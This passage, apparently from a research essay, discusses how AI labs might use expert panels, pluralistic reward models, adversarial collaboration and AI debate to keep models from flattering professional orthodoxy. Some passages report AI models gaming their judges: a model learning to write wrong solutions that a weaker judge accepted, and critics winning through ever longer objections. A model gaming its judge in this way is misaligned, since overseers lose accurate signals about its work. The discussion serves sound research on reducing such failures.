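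To use this method with professional schools, their scores must be on a common scale. Adding three points to every score from one school's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it could change which school counts as worst served. One solution is to subtract from each school's scores the average score its reward model gives the untrained assistant's answers.

Other methods can weight the groups differently. *MPO* (2025) shows that protecting the worst-served group and training on a weighted sum of rewards are closely related, and argues that both have practical limitations. It proposes combining the preferences after training instead. That could suit a laboratory that expects to revise its weights as evidence arrives.

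Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, keep one reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range means something missing from the data, such as the rater's school, affects the choice. They tested this on Anthropic comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They did not tell the model which instruction a rater had followed. The answers themselves, rather than hidden causes, accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

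So the method detected a hidden division, but it came from different instructions given to crowd-workers, not from experts belonging to different schools. The researchers also ranked answers by the low end of their predicted range of scores, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to elicit harm, the better version of the model then preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 13% of the time, compared with 25% under ordinary training. In a professional dispute, the same rule would penalise any answer that one school rejects, even a correct one.

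Later researchers have refined the idea. Comparisons alone cannot determine how wide the ranges should be, because doubling every average score and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough quality labels, such as "good" or "bad", from other reward models or an AI judge. An expert panel could supply those labels instead, which would avoid importing the AI judge's preferences. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict scores that cluster around several values, and it did so more often for answers that had divided human raters. Those ratings came from a general-purpose dataset, not a professional panel.

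A range of scores doesn't show who disagrees. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticises these models for not accounting for the same person making many choices. If 30% of a panel dislikes each of ten answers, the objectors might be the same monetarists every time or different people with unrelated complaints. A laboratory would want to treat those cases differently.

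A fourth approach models every rater individually. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 members of the public had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its system predicts how each rater would score a new comment. A user chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted scores within each, and reports the median of those averages.

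The system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made the same prediction for every rater. A version given only each rater's demographic groups was off by 0.81. If schools of thought work the same way, knowing that a rater is a Keynesian will help predict her ratings, but knowing her past ratings will help more.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 online moderators to choose juries, and their choices changed 14% of the system's decisions. The system can find the smallest change in a jury's makeup that would reverse its verdict. If replacing one of twelve jurors on an economics panel would turn approval of an answer into rejection, the laboratory should not treat the approval as settled.

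The raters in this experiment were not experts, and a professional panel would be much smaller. Learning one expert's preferences still seems possible with a few hundred ratings and a capable model. Lin and colleagues had mixed success fine-tuning a small model on each expert's scores, but the reward models trained on two individual PhD researchers' ratings did much better at the easier task of choosing between two ideas.

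None of these experiments recruited experts from rival schools, so they show that the methods can preserve some kinds of disagreement, but not that the methods reduce flattery of professional orthodoxy. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues in which the choice of raters, the handling of disagreement and the rating scale all changed a model's behaviour. Jafari and colleagues, who studied the three disagreeing psychiatrists, recommend preserving such disagreement but did not train a model to do so.

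### When balance becomes an error

Giving rival schools equal influence can produce false balance, which means presenting two views as equally well supported when the evidence favours one. Suppose two schools disagree about 1,000 factual questions, and the majority school is right about 900. A reward that always follows the majority is right 90% of the time. One that favours neither school is right half the time, correcting 50 of the majority's errors but adding 450 new ones.

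Protecting the worst-served school can be just as harmful. Suppose the majority's reward model gives a correct answer 2 points, the minority's gives it −2, and both give a vague answer 0. If the schools are weighted 90% and 10%, the correct answer scores 1.6 and wins. If the laboratory instead protects the worst-served school, the correct answer scores −2 and loses to the vague one, so the minority has in effect vetoed a true statement.

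A supporter of mixed panels can reply that an assistant need not pick a side. It can state the dispute, summarise the evidence and say how likely each view is to be right. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, gives a way to compare this policy with picking a side. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the view is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

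| How often the majority is right | Treat the majority view as certain | Call it 50–50 | State the majority's true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Stating the true chance is best in every row, so the reply is correct in principle. But when the majority is right 90% of the time, stating the true chance is only slightly better than deferring completely, and calling the question even is much worse than both. Calling it even beats deferring completely only when the majority is right less than 75% of the time. A laboratory that cannot estimate the chances should therefore be reluctant to treat a question as even when there is a strong consensus, and more willing to do so where the profession's record is poor.

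The table measures only stated probabilities. A patient deciding on treatment might benefit more than the scores suggest from hearing that there is a 10% chance her doctors are wrong, especially if the treatment is dangerous. She might also want to know the minority's evidence.

Estimating the chance that a view is right takes more than counting the experts who hold it, because a view's popularity partly reflects which departments train the most students. A better starting point is how often the majority turned out to be right in similar disputes. A specialist in research methods could then adjust that figure for the strength of the studies on the particular question.

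Experts from each school can check whether an answer describes their position and best evidence accurately, and whether it leaves out a serious objection. This is easier than judging which school is right. Two economists who disagree about the effects of a minimum wage may still agree that they are comparing different places, and that an answer explains this correctly. A reward based on these judgements would favour accurate descriptions without requiring the schools to resolve their disagreement.

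Under this arrangement, each school has a reason to ask for more space for its own views, and an assistant could learn that describing a dispute is a safe way to answer everything. To prevent the latter, the training data should include settled questions on which a plain statement of the fact is rated above an answer that invents a dispute.

An assistant may also describe a dispute fairly at first, then abandon one side when the user objects. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes testing the second reply as well as the first, and rewarding a change of position only when the user has supplied new evidence or a new argument. It notes that the agreement penalty derived by Shapira and colleagues does not by itself reward principled disagreement. Raters from both schools could run this test by playing users who argue for their own school.

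### Assumptions that every school shares

In the 1970s, physicians treated stomach ulcers with drugs to reduce acid, while surgeons cut the nerves that stimulate acid production or removed part of the stomach. Both groups regarded acid as the main problem. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall in Australia found that a bacterium was involved, and doctors now cure many ulcers with antibiotics.

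A panel split evenly between physicians and surgeons in 1975 could have produced a balanced answer about drugs and operations, but the panel would probably still have marked down an answer that recommended antibiotics. The panel's diversity would have made the error harder to notice, because a reader might have taken the agreement between physicians and surgeons on the cause as strong evidence.

Mixing schools cannot average out an error like this. If raters in every school choose the orthodox one of two equally supported answers 70% of the time, a mixed panel also chooses it 70% of the time. The reward model still learns to score the orthodox answer 0.85 points higher, however the laboratory assigns seats and weights. Separate reward models don't help either, because they all learn the same difference.

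The calculation of r also misses shared errors if the answer key came from the same profession, but a key from outside that profession can reveal them. In Kohli's experiment, all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, although they came from seven developers.

Sometimes only a few people know the right answer. Kong, Li and colleagues (2021) ran four crowdsourcing experiments in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*. On one question, 74 people gave the most popular answer, which was wrong, and only three gave the correct one. Their method asks people for their own answer and for the answers they expect others to give. It favours answers from people who can predict the common mistakes, on the theory that someone who has recognised an error can usually still imagine making it. In these experiments, its top-ranked answers were much more accurate than the most popular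 ones.

A laboratory could ask its experts the same two questions and look for a minority that understands the majority better than the majority understands it. But the method can only promote an answer that somebody gives. A panel of ulcer specialists in 1975 might not have included anyone who suggested a bacterium as the cause. Warren was a pathologist, so adding experts from an adjacent discipline would have improved the odds a little, though most pathologists at the time probably blamed acid too.

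## Setting experts to argue against each other

Raters usually work alone, even on a mixed panel, so an economist who likes an answer never hears another economist's objection to it. A laboratory can instead have experts argue about the answers before anyone picks the better one.

A laboratory can appoint a critic, often called a devil's advocate. Suppose a panel in 2005 compared two answers about an arthritic knee, and most of its members preferred the one recommending surgery. The laboratory pays an expert to write the strongest case against that answer, whatever the expert thinks of the operation. Judges who have not yet rated the pair read both answers and the critique, then choose. The reward model learns from their choices, not from the critic's own opinion.

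A real dissenter already believes the opposing case. To find one, the laboratory has everyone rate the answers privately. It then asks a rater who chose the unpopular answer to explain why, and a rater who chose the popular one to reply. Both earn their usual hourly rate whether or not they disagree. New judges read the exchange and choose the label, and the laboratory keeps the private ratings.

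In an adversarial collaboration, before anyone looks at the evidence, experts from both sides agree in writing on what findings would decide between them. For the knee operation, they might have chosen a trial comparing it with sham surgery and specified how large a difference in pain would count. A neutral researcher then finds or collects the evidence. The laboratory pays for the whole project, and the label comes from the agreed test, so neither side has to admit it was wrong. The laboratory can use one result to label every answer about the operation. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, answers that state this should get the better label.

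### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the first experiment, in which groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award for a personal injury. All the participants favoured a low sum. The experimenters had scripted the messages each participant saw from the others. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases.

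People who faced a sincere dissenter afterwards listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides more evenly, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate. In one version, everybody knew that she believed the case she was arguing, but that didn't help. People came up with more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones, only when nobody had asked her to argue. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade someone who is playing a part.

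These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they reached a correct answer. The groups also knew that the experimenter had assigned the role. Judges in a rating pipeline could read a critique without knowing why its author wrote it, which might remove some of the disadvantage.

Real disagreement also did better in other experiments. Groups often look for information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that real disagreement reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. The two methods may work well together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing choice when their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

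Disagreement can help even if nobody starts with the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Members could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when all their first choices were wrong. Disagreement might therefore catch errors that every school shares, but only if the members already hold the necessary facts between them, which physicians and surgeons arguing about ulcers in 1975 probably did not.

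### Agreeing in advance on the evidence

The best-known recent adversarial collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, it arises when information spreads widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front. Before the experiment, supporters of both theories agreed on predictions and on what would count as a pass or a fail (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters.

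Integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory each passed some tests and failed others. Supporters of the first expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. Supporters of the second expected a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared. The researchers found neither. The neutral team declined to give an overall verdict, and each camp added its own interpretation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters have also published their own reading of the data. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan further tests in monkeys and mice.

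A laboratory could still have used the result to grade answers. An answer that presents either failed prediction as established should lose points, whether or not the theory's supporters have changed their minds.

Adversarial collaboration is much harder when the decisive evidence is decades away. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts in the field. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

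The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group moved, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as avoiding shutdown, but the institute expects the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

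If the median hours were typical, participants spent about 1,200 hours on the project. At $90 an hour, that would cost roughly $110,000 for one question, and the only resulting label would be "experts disagree".

People who complete adversarial collaborations rarely concede. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None thought the results favoured the other side. Of the 29, 27 would still consider doing it again, but the survey reached no one who had abandoned a project.

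Opinions can move further when the question is narrow. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues report a 2026 project on why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models listed the points in dispute and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in how confident they were in the main hypotheses. The project had no comparison group, so the AI assistance may not have caused this change.

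### AI debaters as an aid to judges

Experts' time is expensive, so a laboratory might have AI models argue and pay people only to judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed such debates in 2018. Early results were mixed, and some successes came from debaters quoting a text that the judge couldn't see.

More recent experiments have used judges with strong prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong side half the time. Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

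The paper reports that mainstream judges benefited most, finishing 15 points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser. Half of that difference arose because the single adviser made them less accurate. Debate itself helped sceptics and mainstream judges equally, by about 7 points, at least on these claims. But the answer key came from scientific articles, so the experiment can't show whether debate helps people find the truth when the scientific literature is wrong.

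Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above guessing. A single adviser did not help. The best method was to have several people read the debate and vote separately, then weight their votes by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group instead added no benefit.

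AI judges were less reliable. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, and when they gave it a true one, debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93%. Results for other models varied, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs. On panels of seven copies of Claude, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). On panels that mixed models and personas, judges in the minority gave up a wrong answer more often (27.8% against 11.1%). A laboratory that replaces its human judges with copies of one AI model could therefore lose the benefit of the debate.

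A full debate may also be unnecessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI critics comment on solutions to programming and logic problems. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than only summarising them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Before paying for critiques, a laboratory can test its critics and judges on the same questions with known answers. If the critics do no better, their critiques may not be worth buying.

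Critics can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the best accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher. The researchers could see when the judge was failing because mathematics has checkable answers, but a laboratory might not notice the same failure in a dispute between economists.

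### How arguing can make the labels worse

Judges may reward a critic for being persuasive. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem until the researchers limited the length of its objections. A human expert who earns a bonus for every overturned answer could learn the same habit. The warning sign is that, on questions that outside evidence has settled, the critic wins about as often against correct answers as against wrong ones. If judges were rewarding persuasiveness, the trained reward model would also start to prefer the dissenting answer in matched pairs where the evidence is balanced.

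Even honest arguments can make judges less accurate if the judges are usually right to begin with. In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges abandoned 13% of their right answers after a debate and corrected 43% of their wrong ones. They gained overall because they started at only 64% accuracy. At the same rates, a panel with 900 right labels out of 1,000 would lose about 121 right labels and correct only 43 wrong ones, so its accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%. Debate at these rates helps only judges who start below about 76%. Experts should be harder to talk out of a right answer in their own field, but this panel would benefit only if it lost fewer than 5% of its right labels.

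Paying raters to disagree can produce objections they don't believe. If a laboratory offers a bonus for disagreement and the share of dissenting ratings jumps from 15% to 40%, most of the new dissent is probably insincere. Private ratings collected before the dispute make this easier to detect, because a rater who is feigning disagreement will often have chosen the popular answer there. The laboratory can also show raters some old items again, with no bonus, and see whether they still object.

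A debate between experts changes little if every judge shares the orthodoxy. A laboratory can check judges for this bias by giving them the same settled disputes it uses to test reward models. If they side with the correct argument 85% of the time when it is orthodox but only 40% of the time when it contradicts the orthodoxy, dissenters are losing for reasons other than the evidence. The laboratory can also compare the verdicts of judges from two schools of thought before and after they read the debate. If the schools remain just as far apart, the debate has probably persuaded no one.

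AI debaters could add to this problem. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, although the judge was also an AI model. A model that has absorbed mainstream economics may therefore write a weak case for a rival school. *Who Does What?* cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate assigned mainly to challenge the majority had little effect on how well groups used AI advice. An economist from the rival school should check the AI's case before judges see it.

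### How to spend 1,000 expert hours

Arguing takes time. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, describes an experiment with 25 groups. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions than groups that debated a plan and a counterplan, but took longer to finish. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes each, but AI models did the arguing and each session had only one judge.

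Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 expert hours, worth $90,000 at $90 an hour. One rater from each of two schools spends 15 minutes on every item, which costs half an hour. A dispute adds two hours, because both raters write for 30 minutes and three judges read for 20 minutes each. The schools split on a quarter of the items. (All of these figures are invented.)

If every item goes to a dispute, each takes 2.5 hours and the budget covers 400 items. Disputing only the split items reduces the average to one hour, so the budget covers 1,000. Some AI systems already limit debate in this way. In *MediHive*, a group of medical AI agents debates a question only if agreement falls below a set level, such as 80%.

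To compare accuracy, suppose the two schools are right on 90% of the items where they agree, and a dispute produces the right label for 70% of the items where they split. The right label may be a preference for an answer that describes the disagreement. Suppose also that disputes about items the schools agree on change labels at the rates from the COVID-19 experiment.

| Plan | Items labelled | Right labels | Shared errors corrected |
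|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute every item | 400 | 317 (79%) | 13 of 30 |
| Dispute only split items | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 0 of 75 |

Disputing only the split items gives more labels, and more accurate ones, than disputing every item. This result depends on how easily the judges abandon right answers. If they never did, disputing every item would raise accuracy to 88%, though on only 400 items. A laboratory that needs a small, very accurate test set might then prefer to dispute every item.

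But disputing only the items on which the two schools split misses every error they share, and those shared errors cause models to flatter orthodoxy. The laboratory could reserve some hours to look for them. With 900 items, the first ratings take 450 hours and the 225 disputes over split items take another 450. The last 100 hours could cover 45 disputes about items on which the schools agree, plus 10 hours of checking.

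If the laboratory chose the items at random, about four or five of those 45 labels would be wrong. At the same rates as before, judges would overturn about seven labels, but only two of those would be wrong. The laboratory should therefore have a specialist in research methods check the evidence behind each overturned label, and change the label only if the check supports it. It will find more errors if it picks agreed items that rest on weak studies, and if the critic comes from outside both schools.

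When experts disagree about an item whose answer depends on values, they should not be asked to debate it, because they cannot settle by argument what a patient ought to want.
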